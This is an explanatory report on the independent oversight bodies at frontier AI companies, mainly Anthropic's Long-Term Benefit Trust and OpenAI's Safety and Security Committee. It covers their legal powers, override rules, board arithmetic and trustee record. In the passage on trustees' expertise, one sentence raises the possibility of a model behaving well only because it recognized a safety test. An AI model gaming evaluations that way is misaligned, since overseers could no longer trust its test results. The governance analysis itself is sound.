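# Independent trustees and oversight committees inside frontier AI companies

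## What an embedded oversight body is and what to check in one

Some companies that build the most capable AI systems have set up a small group inside their own legal structure to look after the public's interest in what the company does. Such a group is an embedded body, whether it is a trust, a committee or a panel, and its members are overseers. Management means the chief executive and the other officers. Overseers sit closer to the company's decisions than a government inspector or an outside auditor, but they hold their seats under documents that the company helped to write, and much depends on what those documents allow.

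One of the two main examples is Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (the Trust), which holds a special class of stock that lets it elect and remove a majority of the company's directors. The trustees are to have no financial stake in the company, according to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed just before the company sold shares to the public in November 2026.

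OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee is a board committee of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that appoints the directors of OpenAI's for-profit company. Zico Kolter, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University, heads the committee. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that the committee can halt new AI systems that look dangerous.

### Boards, owners and the people outside

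A board of directors has legal authority over a company's business. It sets long-term plans and hires and fires the top executives, who handle the rest. Stockholders normally elect the directors. Both Anthropic and OpenAI's for-profit company are Delaware corporations, so the Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers* subchapter applies to them. Under it, the holders of a majority of the voting shares can usually remove any director, with or without cause. The Trust depends on an exception in the same subchapter. A company's charter can give one class of stock the right to elect particular directors, and then only the holders of that class can remove those directors without cause.

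Directors owe fiduciary duties, which are legal obligations to act in someone else's interests instead of their own. The State of Delaware's *The Delaware Way* describes two. The duty of loyalty prohibits self-dealing and requires good faith toward the corporation, and the duty of care requires directors to inform themselves before they decide. Courts let a decision stand, even if it turns out badly, as long as most of the directors had no conflicting interest and acted carefully and in good faith.

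These duties run to the corporation and its stockholders, which can limit directors' choices. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, gave the sale of Twitter as an example in ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026). Elon Musk's offer was so far above the valuation by the directors' advisers that, in Gadinis's view, the directors would have breached their duties by refusing it, even if they had thought Musk the wrong person to police public debate.

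For most products this arrangement works tolerably well, because customers, workers and suppliers can bargain with the company or walk away. It works less well for externalities, the harms that a transaction imposes on people who never agreed to it. Anthropic made this problem the core of its case when it announced the Trust in 2023, comparing AI with factory pollution and with the risks that banks create for the whole financial system. An AI company's owners and managers profit from releasing a model early. If the model turns out to be unsafe, much of the harm may fall on strangers, who have no right to elect the directors or sue them. Competition makes this worse. After OpenAI released ChatGPT, Google announced that it would "recalibrate" the level of risk it was willing to take. *How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) cites this as a sign of commercial pressure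 on safety.

### How much force each legal form has

Both companies are public benefit corporations (PBCs), a type of for-profit company that Delaware created in 2013. A PBC's directors must balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company materially affects, and a public benefit stated in the charter. The benefit stated in Anthropic's charter is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term good.

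The duty is weaker than it sounds. Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter, a company's public benefit purpose gives directors no duty to members of the public. Directors meet their duty to stockholders and the corporation if their decision is informed and disinterested, unless no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve it. Only stockholders can sue over how directors balance these interests, and they need 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less. Anthropic (2026) sold its shares at $83. At that price, about 24,100 shares would meet the $2 million threshold, and many investors could hold that many.

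Stockholders who sue the directors of a public benefit corporation (PBC) may still find it hard to win. The Delaware Court of Chancery first ruled on the duties of PBC directors in July 2026, in a case about a financing that would raise investors' stake in a company from roughly 25% to nearly 85%. The court dismissed the other stockholders' claims. *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations* (Simmerman, Greecher and Griffin-Stanco, 2026) concludes that a PBC board should have significant protection when it acts on good information, without conflicts and with a rational purpose. PBC status therefore lets directors put safety ahead of profit but gives nobody outside the company a way to make them do so. Anthropic cited this lack of accountability as a reason for adding the Trust.

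OpenAI's charter is stricter on one subject, safety and security. Under the company's agreement with the California Attorney General (2025), the for-profit's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission on these issues, not stockholders' financial interests. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group critical of OpenAI's restructuring, calls this the most important of the 20 concessions that California and Delaware obtained. But the rule only limits what directors may consider, so someone still has to notice when they break it.

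An oversight body can take the form of a purpose trust, whose trustees hold property to advance a stated aim. In an ordinary trust, they hold it for particular people, who can go to court if the trustees misbehave. A purpose trust need not have such people, so Delaware's statute, as amended by the Delaware General Assembly's *House Bill No. 103* in August 2025, relies on an "enforcer" appointed by the trust's terms or the Court of Chancery. Unless the trust's terms provide otherwise, a person with only a general public interest in the purpose cannot petition the court to appoint one. Morley, Berger and Simmerman, who helped draft the arrangement as Anthropic's outside lawyers, write in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* that the company and certain large, long-standing stockholders can enforce the Trust's terms. That is an odd choice, because the Trust exists partly to restrain those same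 parties. A purpose trust's power over a company comes only from the property it holds, which in this case is stock with the right to elect directors.

A board committee instead gets its power from a board resolution or the bylaws. It consists of directors and can exercise the board's full authority over the business, but only to the extent that the resolution or bylaws provide, and it cannot amend the bylaws. A board that grants power by resolution can therefore generally withdraw it by resolution, unless something else prevents it, such as an agreement with a state.

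An advisory panel is the weakest kind of oversight body. Corporate law gives it no authority, and Schuett and colleagues note that an ethics board usually cannot force the directors to do anything. When Axon, the maker of the Taser, announced plans for Taser-equipped drones in schools without first consulting its ethics board, nine of the eleven members resigned. But a company can choose to bind itself to a panel's rulings, as Meta does with its Oversight Board on Facebook and Instagram content. A body's name is therefore a poor guide to its power, and a reader has to find the document that makes its decisions binding.

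### Tripartism

The idea of bringing a third party into business oversight is much older than frontier AI companies. In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), Ayres and Braithwaite called it tripartism, in which a public-interest group joins the regulator and the company as a full participant in regulation.

Regulators and companies often do best by cooperating, but the repeated contact that sustains cooperation also gives companies a way to win over or bribe regulators. Ayres and Braithwaite were trying to solve this problem. In an example they take from the regulation scholar John Scholz, a flexible regulator and an honest firm remove 100 tons of sulfur from the air at a cost to the firm of $2 million, while a rigid regulator and an evasive firm remove 75 tons at a cost of $3 million. Yet a firm that cheats a trusting regulator pays only $1 million, so cooperation survives only where the two sides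 expect to keep meeting. An earlier study of 96 Australian agencies, which Braithwaite worked on, found more cooperative enforcement where the same inspectors dealt regularly with the same firms. Ayres and Braithwaite concede that this finding could reflect either healthy cooperation or capture. In *Responsive regulation*, a later online summary, Braithwaite says more bluntly that without a third party, "money power" will capture and corrupt regulation.

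Under tripartism the third party has three entitlements:

1. The group and all its members get all the information that the regulator has.
2. The group has a seat at the table when the regulator and the company make deals.
3. The group has the same standing as the regulator to sue or prosecute under the statute.

Workplace safety is Ayres and Braithwaite's simplest case of tripartism. An elected union safety representative accompanies the inspector, attends the closing meeting, receives the report, and can pursue enforcement if the inspector fails, without good reason, to act. Most Australian states had adopted something close to this by the time of their book. A representative in a workplace without a union could have the same rights but get little from them, because they would have no one to turn to for technical or legal help. Ayres and Braithwaite write that tripartism will not work where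 the weaker party has no base of power or information.

Ayres and Braithwaite also accept that a company can capture the third party. Their remedy is to keep the seat contestable, so that rival groups, and rival candidates within each group, are ready to replace anyone who becomes too lenient. This may not be enough. They call their own case purely theoretical, and *Self‐interest and responsive regulation*, a critique of their book, argues that they underrate the subtle influence of interest groups.

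An overseer inside an AI company meets the three conditions only partly, and comes closest on information. Anthropic's trustees can request what they reasonably need, and Kolter attends the for-profit's board meetings and receives "all director information regarding safety and security". But Anthropic may withhold some material, and no wider membership has the right to see the same papers and check the overseers' work.

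The Committee also has a real role, but as part of the company. California and OpenAI negotiated over the Committee when they made their 2025 agreement, but it was not a party to that agreement.

The gap is widest on standing. Replacing directors or halting a system may do more than a lawsuit would, but those powers come from corporate documents, and neither body has a regulator's authority to prosecute. The Trust's stock carries no economic rights, so it is hard to see how the Trust could meet even the $2 million threshold for a suit over the balancing duty on its own. The Trust's seats are also not open to contest, because sitting trustees choose their successors.

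A deeper mismatch is that tripartism assumes a working regulator for the third party to join. Morley and colleagues report that Anthropic's founders built the Trust believing that outside laws and norms did not yet constrain AI companies the way they constrain makers of other powerful technologies. In that setting, an embedded body partly stands in for the missing regulator, which is a more demanding job than Ayres and Braithwaite had in mind.

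### The five checks

Anyone judging or designing an embedded body can put five questions to its rules and its record.

| Check | Question | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Appointment and removal | Who chooses the overseers, and who can end their service? | Management controls the choice or the renewal, or seats stay empty |
| Powers | What can the body bring about by its own vote? | It can only advise, review or recommend |
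| Information and staff | What can overseers learn without going through management, and who works for them? | Everything they read comes from the people they oversee |
| Independence | What would an overseer lose by refusing management? | Executives sit on the body, or overseers have money or jobs at stake |
| Who can overrule or dissolve the body | Who can change, bypass or end it without its consent? | The people it restrains can do so, or the rule is secret |

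An oversight body can lose its board majority when one of its seats is vacant. In early October 2026 the Trust had the right to fill four of Anthropic's seven board seats, but one of the four was vacant. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), the Trust had elected three of the remaining directors and stockholders had elected the other three, and the chief executive was entitled to break a tie.

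The power to look for is a release veto, which lets the body delay or stop the release of a model. The Committee had no veto when OpenAI (2024) announced it, and its task was to make recommendations to the full board. It also failed the independence check because management was helping to oversee itself. Its members included the chief executive, Sam Altman, and five of the company's own technical and policy experts. The terms in the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) increase the Committee's independence by requiring that, within a year of the restructuring, its chair be someone who does not sit on the for-profit's board.

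A company can easily promise overseers information in general terms. Schuett and colleagues observe that many directors work part-time and rely on management for information, so they need an independent ally within the company. The union example suggests checking whether overseers can hire their own technical experts with money that management cannot cut off.

A trustee's independence depends on their job prospects at the company as well as their current shareholdings. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, reports that Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar left the Trust in August 2026 to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer. His move shows the remaining trustees that a senior post at the company is a possible next step, though it proves nothing about his conduct as a trustee.

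An overseer can be independent without being hostile to the company. Ayres and Braithwaite model capture as the weight, from 0 to 1, that a regulator puts on the firm's interests. Some weight can help, because a regulator who counts the firm's costs has less reason to punish a firm that is cooperating. If the weight is too high, the regulator keeps cooperating with a firm that cheats. As the weight increases in this model, the harmful effect may appear before the useful one.

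The last check concerns the override, a rule by which stockholders, founders or others can change, bypass or end the body. A large enough supermajority of stockholders can amend the Trust's terms without the trustees' consent. According to loops, the trust agreement is not public, which makes the rule hard for an outsider to assess. Anyone reading an override also has to find out whose votes count toward it, because a few stockholders may hold a majority. Since the share sale, Anthropic's seven co-founders have together controlled 50.1% of the vote on matters that go to stockholders generally. OpenAI must notify Delaware's attorney general in advance of significant changes in governance, which at least gives a public official time to object.

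## Reading the rules of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

The agreement that governs the Trust stayed private for about three years, and loops still described it as private on October 7, 2026. Nineteen days later, Anthropic filed it with the US securities regulator as part of the paperwork for its share sale. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) lists the trust and founder agreements as Exhibits 99.1 and 99.2. Anthropic blacked out large parts of its commercial contracts, and the withheld items Rijo lists are commercial details such as chip prices and revenue targets.

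Anyone who has to judge the Trust can now read its terms. Most commentary on it was written before that was possible, and some describes rules that Anthropic has since replaced. Anthropic announced one structure in 2023, and a different one has been in force since the share sale closed on November 20, 2026.

### The 2023 design

Anthropic wrote its first plan, for a "Long-Term Benefit Committee", into its investment documents in 2021. The committee was not due to elect a director until 2023, and the company used the time to have lawyers look for weaknesses in the design and improve it. Anthropic explained in 2023 that the result was a purpose trust under Delaware law with five trustees. A Delaware trust institution serves alongside them as an administrative trustee, with narrow duties that keep the arrangement under Delaware law.

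The Trust's purpose is the same as the company's. Trustees must use their powers to ensure that Anthropic strikes the balance the law requires of a PBC. This is weaker than an instruction to put safety first. A trustee who gave no weight to profit would arguably break the Trust's terms, which the company and certain stockholders can enforce. They can do so only against trustees who depart from the purpose, so their right is narrower than an override.

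The Trust's Class T stock gave it the power to elect first one, then two, then three of the board's five directors at the time. This number would grow as time passed or as Anthropic reached fundraising milestones, and the Trust would elect a majority within four years regardless. Anthropic said it phased in this power because it wanted a chance to correct an experimental structure and thought a young company works best with few people to satisfy. At the same time, it created a board seat for its newer investors to fill, to give them their own voice.

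Class T stock also entitled the Trust to advance notice of certain actions that could significantly alter the company or its business. Notice gives trustees time to object or to change the directors before a vote, but it does not require anyone to wait for the trustees' agreement.

### What the share sale changed

By the autumn of 2026 the board had seven seats, and the Trust had the right to fill four. On September 17 Anthropic merged every thousand Class T shares into one, which left the Trust with a single share but did not change its power. The creation of new classes of stock mattered more. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October, sets out five classes, and the final prospectus keeps them.

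| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| T | The Trust (one share) | Electing and removing four of the seven directors | None |
| F | A company owned by seven co-founders (one share) | General stockholder matters, with 50.1% of the vote, including the other three directors | None |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | None |
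| A | Public investors, the co-founders and others | General stockholder matters, with 49.9% of the vote between them | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | Nothing, unless the law requires a vote | Yes, the same as Class A |

Class F gives the founders control of the general vote. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, explains that issuing new stock cannot dilute it, and that the founders keep it even if they give away nearly all their other shares. If most of the founders cannot agree on how to vote, the share's votes split in the same proportions as the public's Class A votes. The share disappears after 90 days with fewer than three of the seven founders remaining at the company.

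That company's seven members include Anthropic's two most senior officers: Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and Daniela Amodei, the president and chair of the board. Dina (2026) reported in *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic* that Mann, whom Anthropic still calls a co-founder, is not a member. If each member has an equal say, four people can direct a majority of the general vote.

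The founders also gained power over the board. Under the charter in force in early October, common stockholders elected two directors and investors holding preferred stock elected a third. Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, reports from the final prospectus that the general vote now fills all three seats, so investors no longer have a guaranteed one. The founders' share is large enough to decide that vote by itself.

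After the sale, large outside investors had money at stake but hardly any votes. Zinner reports that Amazon holds 14.6% of Anthropic's stock and Google 13.4%, both in Class N shares. Seven companies, including Google and Nvidia, bought $26 billion of stock privately alongside the public sale and also received Class N. These shares generally convert to voting Class A shares when sold to an unrelated buyer. That would spread the 49.9% of votes over more shares and leave the founders' 50.1% unchanged.

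### Who chooses the trustees

Anthropic's board picked the first trustees in 2023, after a year-long search. Since then, the sitting trustees have chosen their successors by majority vote. Each term lasts one year, and trustees can renew it without limit.

Management can express its views during this process but has no vote. Morley and colleagues write that, under the 2023 terms, trustees must consult the directors and the chief executive about appointments and consider their views. Under the final prospectus, on Zinner's reading, the trustees give advance notice to the board's nominating and governance committee. A chief executive determined to oppose an appointment could make it awkward, but the trustees could still go ahead.

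Morley and colleagues defend the short term as a way to have trustees regularly reassess one another. But a trustee who has fallen out with the others can also be gone within months, without anyone having to give a reason. If most of the trustees are cautious about confronting the company, a more combative colleague depends on them for reappointment. A longer single term would protect that person better, although it would also protect a bad trustee.

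On the first check, the Trust guards fairly well against management control but poorly against complacency, because nobody outside it can remove a trustee for doing nothing.

### What the trustees can do with their votes

If the trustees became convinced that Anthropic was about to release a dangerous model, they could not veto the release. They could ask for information and argue with the directors. If that failed, they could remove directors whom the Trust had elected and choose others. The new directors would have to inform themselves, win a board vote to delay the release, and get management to obey, replacing the chief executive if necessary.

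Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), an article in a Swiss business magazine, says that the Trust can stop company decisions, which is true only in this indirect way. The route may be good enough for a slow problem, such as a chief executive who keeps cutting the safety budget, but it is badly suited to stopping a release that is days away. Anthropic more or less accepted this in 2023, when it wrote that it did not expect the Trust to intervene in everyday decisions or ordinary commercial strategy. Its example of the Trust's work was making sure that leaders have reason to evaluate future models carefully for catastrophic risks.

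The trustees also cannot instruct the directors they elect. Those directors owe the company the same duties as any other director and have to use their own judgment. The trustees can choose people whose judgment they respect, and can later decline to keep them.

Directors who do want to put the mission first have more freedom than they would at an ordinary company. Directors of an ordinary company that is being sold generally have to seek the best price. Morrison Foerster's *Delaware Court of Chancery Examines Fiduciary Duties of PBC Directors* (2026) reports that, under the July 2026 Delaware ruling on public benefit corporations (PBCs), this duty does not apply to PBC directors, though the court left open whether judges might still scrutinize such a sale more closely than other decisions. Trust-elected directors could thus turn down a very high offer for Anthropic with less legal risk than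 Twitter's directors would have faced.

The Trust and the founders can also block each other on some large decisions. Under Delaware law, a merger or a change to the charter normally needs board approval and then a stockholder vote. The directors elected by the Trust could block it at the board stage if they voted together, and the founders could block it in the stockholder vote. But a board majority can decide anything that needs only a board vote, which includes most of what an AI company does.

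Zinner reports that one of the Trust's four seats carries an additional approval requirement, so the Trust can fill only three of the seven seats entirely by its own decision, one short of a majority. How much this matters depends on who gives the approval and how freely they can refuse it, so both are worth looking for in the charter.

### How one empty seat can change control

According to Anthropic's filings, the Trust's directors make up a majority of the *authorized* members of the board. This means a majority of the seats, including any that are vacant, so they may not be a majority of the directors serving.

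In early October 2026 the pre-sale charter applied and one of the Trust's four seats was empty. Assume, just for the arithmetic, that directors vote according to who elected them:

- With all seven seats filled, the Trust's directors win 4–3.
- With one Trust seat empty, the vote ties at 3–3.
- The charter let the chief executive break a tie. Dario Amodei was one of the three directors elected by stockholders, so the stockholders' side would win.

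The tie-break in effect gives the chief executive a second vote. If a director resigns and the seat stays empty, the tie-break turns a majority for the Trust into a majority for the other side, even if nobody amends a document or overrules a trustee.

Directors rarely vote in blocs like this. Most board decisions are close to unanimous, and the Trust's directors might well side with the chief executive, or a stockholder-elected director with the Trust. How the votes add up matters in a serious dispute, which is the situation the Trust exists for.

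The trustees can usually fix the problem themselves by electing a director to the empty seat. If that seat is the one that requires extra approval, they may also need another party's consent. A vacancy among the Trust's five positions can add to the delay, because four trustees can split 2–2 over whom to elect. One position was vacant when Anthropic filed its final prospectus.

The tie-break comes from the pre-sale charter, and one of the first things to check in the new charter is whether it survived. If it did, it favors the founders more than before, because their shares now elect all three directors whom the Trust does not. A designer could remove the danger with a small change, for example by letting the Trust's remaining directors cast the votes of an empty Trust seat, or by having the trustees name a standby director in advance.

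### Information, staff and money

According to Morley and colleagues, the trustees have the right to request the information and resources they reasonably need. The company can refuse for certain reasons, such as to protect customers' confidential information or to avoid effort and expense that clearly outweigh any benefit to the Trust.

These exceptions sound reasonable, and a company could hardly do without them. But management will usually decide first whether one applies, and trustees cannot easily challenge a refusal to share something they have never seen. Trustees also have to know what to ask for, and they will not request the results of a safety test if they have not heard that it went badly.

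Morley and colleagues describe the company supplying the Trust with resources, but they do not describe the Trust having its own budget or technical staff. This is probably the largest gap in the 2023 design, because most trustees have demanding jobs elsewhere. Their best remedy may be to rely on the directors they elect, who see the board's papers and can question executives in person, but those directors depend on management in the same way.

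The rules support trustees' independence by barring them from having a financial stake in Anthropic, so a delayed release does not lose them money. Directors often receive company stock as pay, which is one reason to have them elected by people who own none. The rule does not cover later jobs at the company, such as the one Cuéllar took.

### Who can overrule the trustees

Morley and colleagues describe three ways to change the Trust's terms under the 2023 design:

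1. The trustees and the stockholders agree to the change.
2. The trustees and the company's directors agree. This route was open only until the Trust could elect most of the directors, presumably because trustees could otherwise have rewritten their powers with the help of people they had chosen.
3. A large enough supermajority of stockholders makes the change without the trustees.

The third route is the override. The 85% threshold that people often cited for it before the share sale comes from an earlier version of Anthropic's charter. Longterm Wiki, a reference site that has an AI model check its entries against the documents, quotes the relevant terms. The threshold was 75% of the voting power until November 2025 and 85% after that. Non-voting preferred stock and the Trust's own shares did not count.

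Even then, the 85% threshold applied to only one of two routes. In the earlier period, the other route required majorities of the founders' stock and the preferred stock. In the later period, its conditions included support from holders of 75% of the founders' voting common stock. If seven founders held equal amounts, six would have had to agree, since five would hold only 71%.

Anthropic then rewrote the charter in September 2026, and loops found no override in the new text. One clause allowed the Trust's stock to become ordinary common stock, but only with the Trust's consent and supermajorities of several other classes of stock. loops concluded that any means of dismantling the Trust must be in the trust agreement.

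The location matters in practice because a charter amendment normally starts with the board, and the Trust elects most of the board. The directors it elects could try to stop an override that required a charter amendment, but they would have less opportunity to stop one that operates through the trust agreement.

The best published reading of the new rules is the writer Zvi Mowshowitz's line-by-line review of the October filing. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) concludes that the founders will largely run Anthropic through their Class F share, and that "with the employees they can overrule" the Trust. This fits the otherwise puzzling Class E stock, which pays nothing and votes only on certain limited matters, of which overruling the Trust is an obvious candidate.

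### Counting an override vote

How such a vote would go depends on whether the rule puts all the votes into one pool or asks each group separately.

If the old 85% threshold still applied to the single pool, the founders' share would supply 50.1% of the total vote. Another 34.9% would have to come from the 49.9% that belongs to Class A, which is about 70% of the Class A votes. Holders of a little over 30% of the Class A votes could therefore block the override.

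The founders would start with part of that 70%. Lichtenberg reports that each of them owns about 240 million Class A shares, roughly 1.7 billion in all. Anthropic has about 17 or 18 billion shares. Amazon, Google and the company's own charitable fund hold about a third of these as non-voting Class N shares, so the founders probably have at least a seventh of the Class A votes. They would then need about two-thirds of everyone else's votes to reach 70%. Rijo found proxies among the exhibits that let Dario Amodei vote the shares of two charities, which cannot revoke them, so a founder can give shares to charity without necessarily taking votes away from the founders' side.

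Mowshowitz's reading is more naturally taken to mean that the founders and the employees vote as separate groups. Under that reading, public investors have no say, and if the founders agree among themselves, the employees decide the outcome. The rule might require only a bare majority of Class E, or a good deal more.

In the first count, the outside holders of Class A stock can protect the Trust, and in the second, the staff can. In both, outside investors cannot override the Trust without the founders, who hold more than half of the general vote, and the founders cannot override it entirely alone. The first count calls for further caution because the founders' 50.1% applies to matters "submitted to stockholders generally", and an override may not be one of those.

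The 85% figure needs to be checked against the trust agreement and the new charter before anyone reuses it. But who holds the votes may matter more than the exact percentage. An 85% threshold is very hard to reach when the shares are spread among thousands of unconnected investors, but much easier when a few colleagues start with most of the votes.

Employees may be an unreliable safeguard. Many joined Anthropic because they worry about AI, and they know more than any investor about what goes on inside the company. But they also work for management and often own stock whose value a delayed release could reduce. Under the rules Rijo describes, a researcher who resigns in protest and joins a competitor loses their voting stock. In 2023, nearly all of OpenAI's staff threatened to leave after the board dismissed the chief executive, and the board gave way. In a similar crisis, Anthropic's employees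 could easily vote against the trustees.

### Is the Trust powerless?

Critics were asking this well before the share sale. They argued that if stockholders can override the Trust by rewriting it without its consent, its power lasts only as long as stockholders tolerate it. While the agreement was private, nobody outside could tell how many votes an override needed or whose votes counted, and a few big investors, perhaps Amazon and Google, might have had enough between them. The critics asked Anthropic to publish the agreement, or at least show it to someone they trusted.

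An override can have this effect even if nobody uses it. Trustees who expect to lose a dispute may not start one, and then the Trust's record will show little conflict whether the Trust is respected or weak. An outsider cannot easily tell which is true from the rules alone.

Anthropic and its lawyers included an override so that the Trust could be fixed without the trustees' permission if they turned out to be incompetent or the structure had a flaw nobody had noticed. The company wrote in 2023 that the Trust was an experiment and that people rarely get something like this right at the first attempt. Morley and colleagues call the override "a kind of failsafe" that also safeguards stockholders. The majority required to use it was to rise as experience accumulated and the technology became more powerful.

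This complaint has some merit. Trustees who choose their own successors and whom nobody can remove would be unaccountable in a way few people would accept from a government agency. The law professor Jesse Fried made a similar complaint to Fortune (2026) about the independent board at Ben & Jerry's, whose members "couldn't easily be removed" whatever harm they did to the company's owner, Unilever.

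The share sale weakened one half of the critics' case and strengthened the other. The fear that a couple of giant investors could quietly dissolve the Trust now looks mistaken, because Anthropic has published the agreement and Amazon and Google hold stock without general votes. But the company's original reason for the override, to protect stockholders from the trustees, is also much weaker. Ordinary stockholders now cannot use the override unless the founders join them, and the founders include the chief executive, whom the Trust is supposed to help hold to account. The override therefore protects management at least as much as it protects investors. This comes close to the sign of failure in the fifth check, that the people whom a body restrains can overrule it, and the employees' vote is the main safeguard against that.

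The Trust still has some power, because the trustees can act first. They can replace directors by their own vote, and those directors can dismiss the chief executive, before anyone has organized an override. The founders would then have to win over a large part of the staff or of the public stockholders, in a public fight that could hurt the share price. Management would probably make concessions to avoid that. The Trust's power is roughly the ability to start a public crisis that it might lose. This is useful in the extreme cases Anthropic had in mind, but of little use in the many smaller disputes about testing and timing, where nobody wants a crisis.

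The balance could also shift over time. If five of the seven founders left the company that holds their share, that share would lapse after 90 days, and the public's Class A stock would elect the three other directors. The Trust's share has no expiry date. Mowshowitz expects the Trust to run Anthropic once enough founders have left. That could take decades, but Anthropic justifies the Trust by citing dangers it expects from AI much sooner.

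## Checking what Anthropic's trustees have done

Anthropic announced the Trust more than three years ago, which is long enough ago to compare the trustees' conduct with their rules. The easiest part of the record to check is who has served.

| Trustee | Main post when appointed | Joined | Left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neil Buddy Shah (chair) | Head of the Clinton Health Access Initiative | 2023 | |
| Kanika Bahl | Head of Evidence Action, a global health charity | 2023 | January 2026 |
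| Zach Robinson | Interim head of Effective Ventures US, a charity | 2023 | January 2026 |
| Jason Matheny | Head of RAND, a policy research organization | 2023 | December 2023 |
| Paul Christiano | Founder of the Alignment Research Center | 2023 | April 2024 |
| Richard Fontaine | Head of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank | June 2025 | |
| Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar | Head of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace | January 2026 | August 2026 |
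| Ben Bernanke | Brookings Institution; former chair of the Federal Reserve | July 2026 | |
| Christopher Stubbs | Harvard astrophysicist | October 2026 | |

Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* introduced the first five trustees. Two of them left within eight months, Matheny to avoid conflicts with RAND's policy work and Christiano to run AI safety at a new US government institute.

The Trust has not had its full five members since Matheny left. For about 22 of the next 36 months it had only three, so two people were enough to elect a new trustee. Matheny's seat stayed empty for a year and a half.

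The trustees choose their own successors, so it is mostly up to them to explain these gaps. Suitable candidates are hard to find, though, because people who understand frontier AI often work for a competitor, a government or an organization that studies AI companies. The first two departures show how quickly such jobs can conflict with a trustee's role.

Cuéllar's departure differed in that he had joined Anthropic's management by August. When Anthropic (2026) announced his appointment in January, he planned to return to Stanford University that summer to lead two academic programs.

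### The directors they elected

The Trust elected its first director later than planned, though it still reached a board majority early. The original plan was for the first director to join in 2023, but Jay Kreps, a co-founder of the data company Confluent, joined in May 2024. Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, followed a year later.

Anthropic promised that the Trust would elect most of the board within four years. Ewan Kingston, a business ethics professor who pieced together the dates in an online discussion, takes that to mean by September 2027. According to Zinner, the Trust gained the right to four of the seven seats in February 2026, about a year and a half before that deadline. The 2023 announcement gave no dates for the steps in between, so it can't be used to judge whether the second seat came on time.

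The Trust took a little longer to use the right. Christopher Liddell, a former finance chief of Microsoft and General Motors, joined the board on February 13. Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, joined on April 14, and Anthropic announced that directors chosen by the Trust were now a majority. Kreps stepped down on May 22, ending the majority after 38 days. loops guesses that the reason was a conflict of interest.

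Kreps's seat was still empty in late October, more than five months later. During that time, Anthropic was preparing its share sale and deciding who would control the company afterward.

It is also unclear who the Trust's four directors were in April. Anthropic's announcement of Liddell did not mention the Trust, although its announcements of Kreps and Hastings had. loops infers by elimination that the Trust elected Liddell. Kingston came to think it more likely that Anthropic was counting its president, Daniela Amodei, as the fourth. If so, the Trust's majority included a member of management and might have been one vote short in a dispute with the chief executive.

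According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese article relaying TechCrunch's reporting, the new charter lets the board's nominating committee reject the trustees' choice for one of the Trust's four seats and put the matter to a vote of employees. The committee can do the same if the trustees try to remove the director in that seat without cause.

*Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report published by KSL, points out that Daniela Amodei sits on the nominating committee. Nasdaq's rules normally require independent directors to handle nominations, but they exempt a company that one holder controls. Anthropic qualifies because the Trust can elect most of the board, so the rules allow Amodei, a founder, to sit on a committee that reviews one of the Trust's own choices.

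The directors the Trust elected hold posts that matter for safety. Hastings is the lead independent director, and Narasimhan and Liddell make up the board's safety and risk committee. Narasimhan has overseen the approval of more than 35 medicines, which is relevant experience for a company that must decide when a product is safe enough to release. Neither he nor Liddell is a specialist in AI safety, though.

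### From AI safety to government and economics

Two of the first five trustees had backgrounds in AI risk. Christiano is a leading researcher in alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue what people intend, and Matheny had spent years on catastrophic risks from new technologies. The other three ran charities. None of the four current trustees is an AI specialist. They come from global health, national security, economics and physics.

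Anthropic and the trustees defend the newer appointments by pointing to the range of AI's effects. When Cuéllar joined, Shah, the chair, argued that AI was becoming a decisive factor in competition between countries and that the Trust needed people who understood this. Dario Amodei made a similar case about national security when Anthropic announced Fontaine's appointment.

A better argument for appointing Bernanke is that, under the Trust's rules, trustees choose directors rather than run safety tests. In an emergency, they may have to replace some of those directors during a public fight with the founders. Bernanke ran the Federal Reserve through the 2008 financial crisis and has little to gain from Anthropic's favor. If he resigned in protest, the financial press would cover it widely. The Next Web's *Anthropic puts the man who steered the Fed through 2008* (2026) calls the appointment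 a "rare institutional heavyweight" for a structure that critics still question.

Trustees can only ask about dangers they know of, and they seem to have no technical staff of their own. A trustee from finance or diplomacy might ask only whether a model had passed a safety test, while an alignment researcher would want to know whether it had behaved well because it recognized the test. Kingston, writing before Stubbs joined, thought the Trust represented foreign policy and economic disruption well but loss of control over AI much less well. Mowshowitz came to a similar view in October, calling the Trust "a good governance body, not an AI safety body."

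The trustees may still take extreme risks seriously. Bernanke endorsed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book which argues that superhuman AI built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. Stubbs belongs to JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government on defense and technology, and is presumably comfortable reading technical evidence. Neither has worked on alignment, but someone who has could fill the fifth seat. The trust has had at least one vacancy for three years.

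### How the trustees work

Anthropic pays the trustees only for their time and service, according to its announcement of Bernanke's appointment. They advise the board and senior executives on critical decisions, particularly about AI's risks and effects on society. According to press reports, they also meet weekly and are in regular contact with the company's leaders. If that is right, they put in far more time than most corporate directors, whose boards typically meet several times a year.

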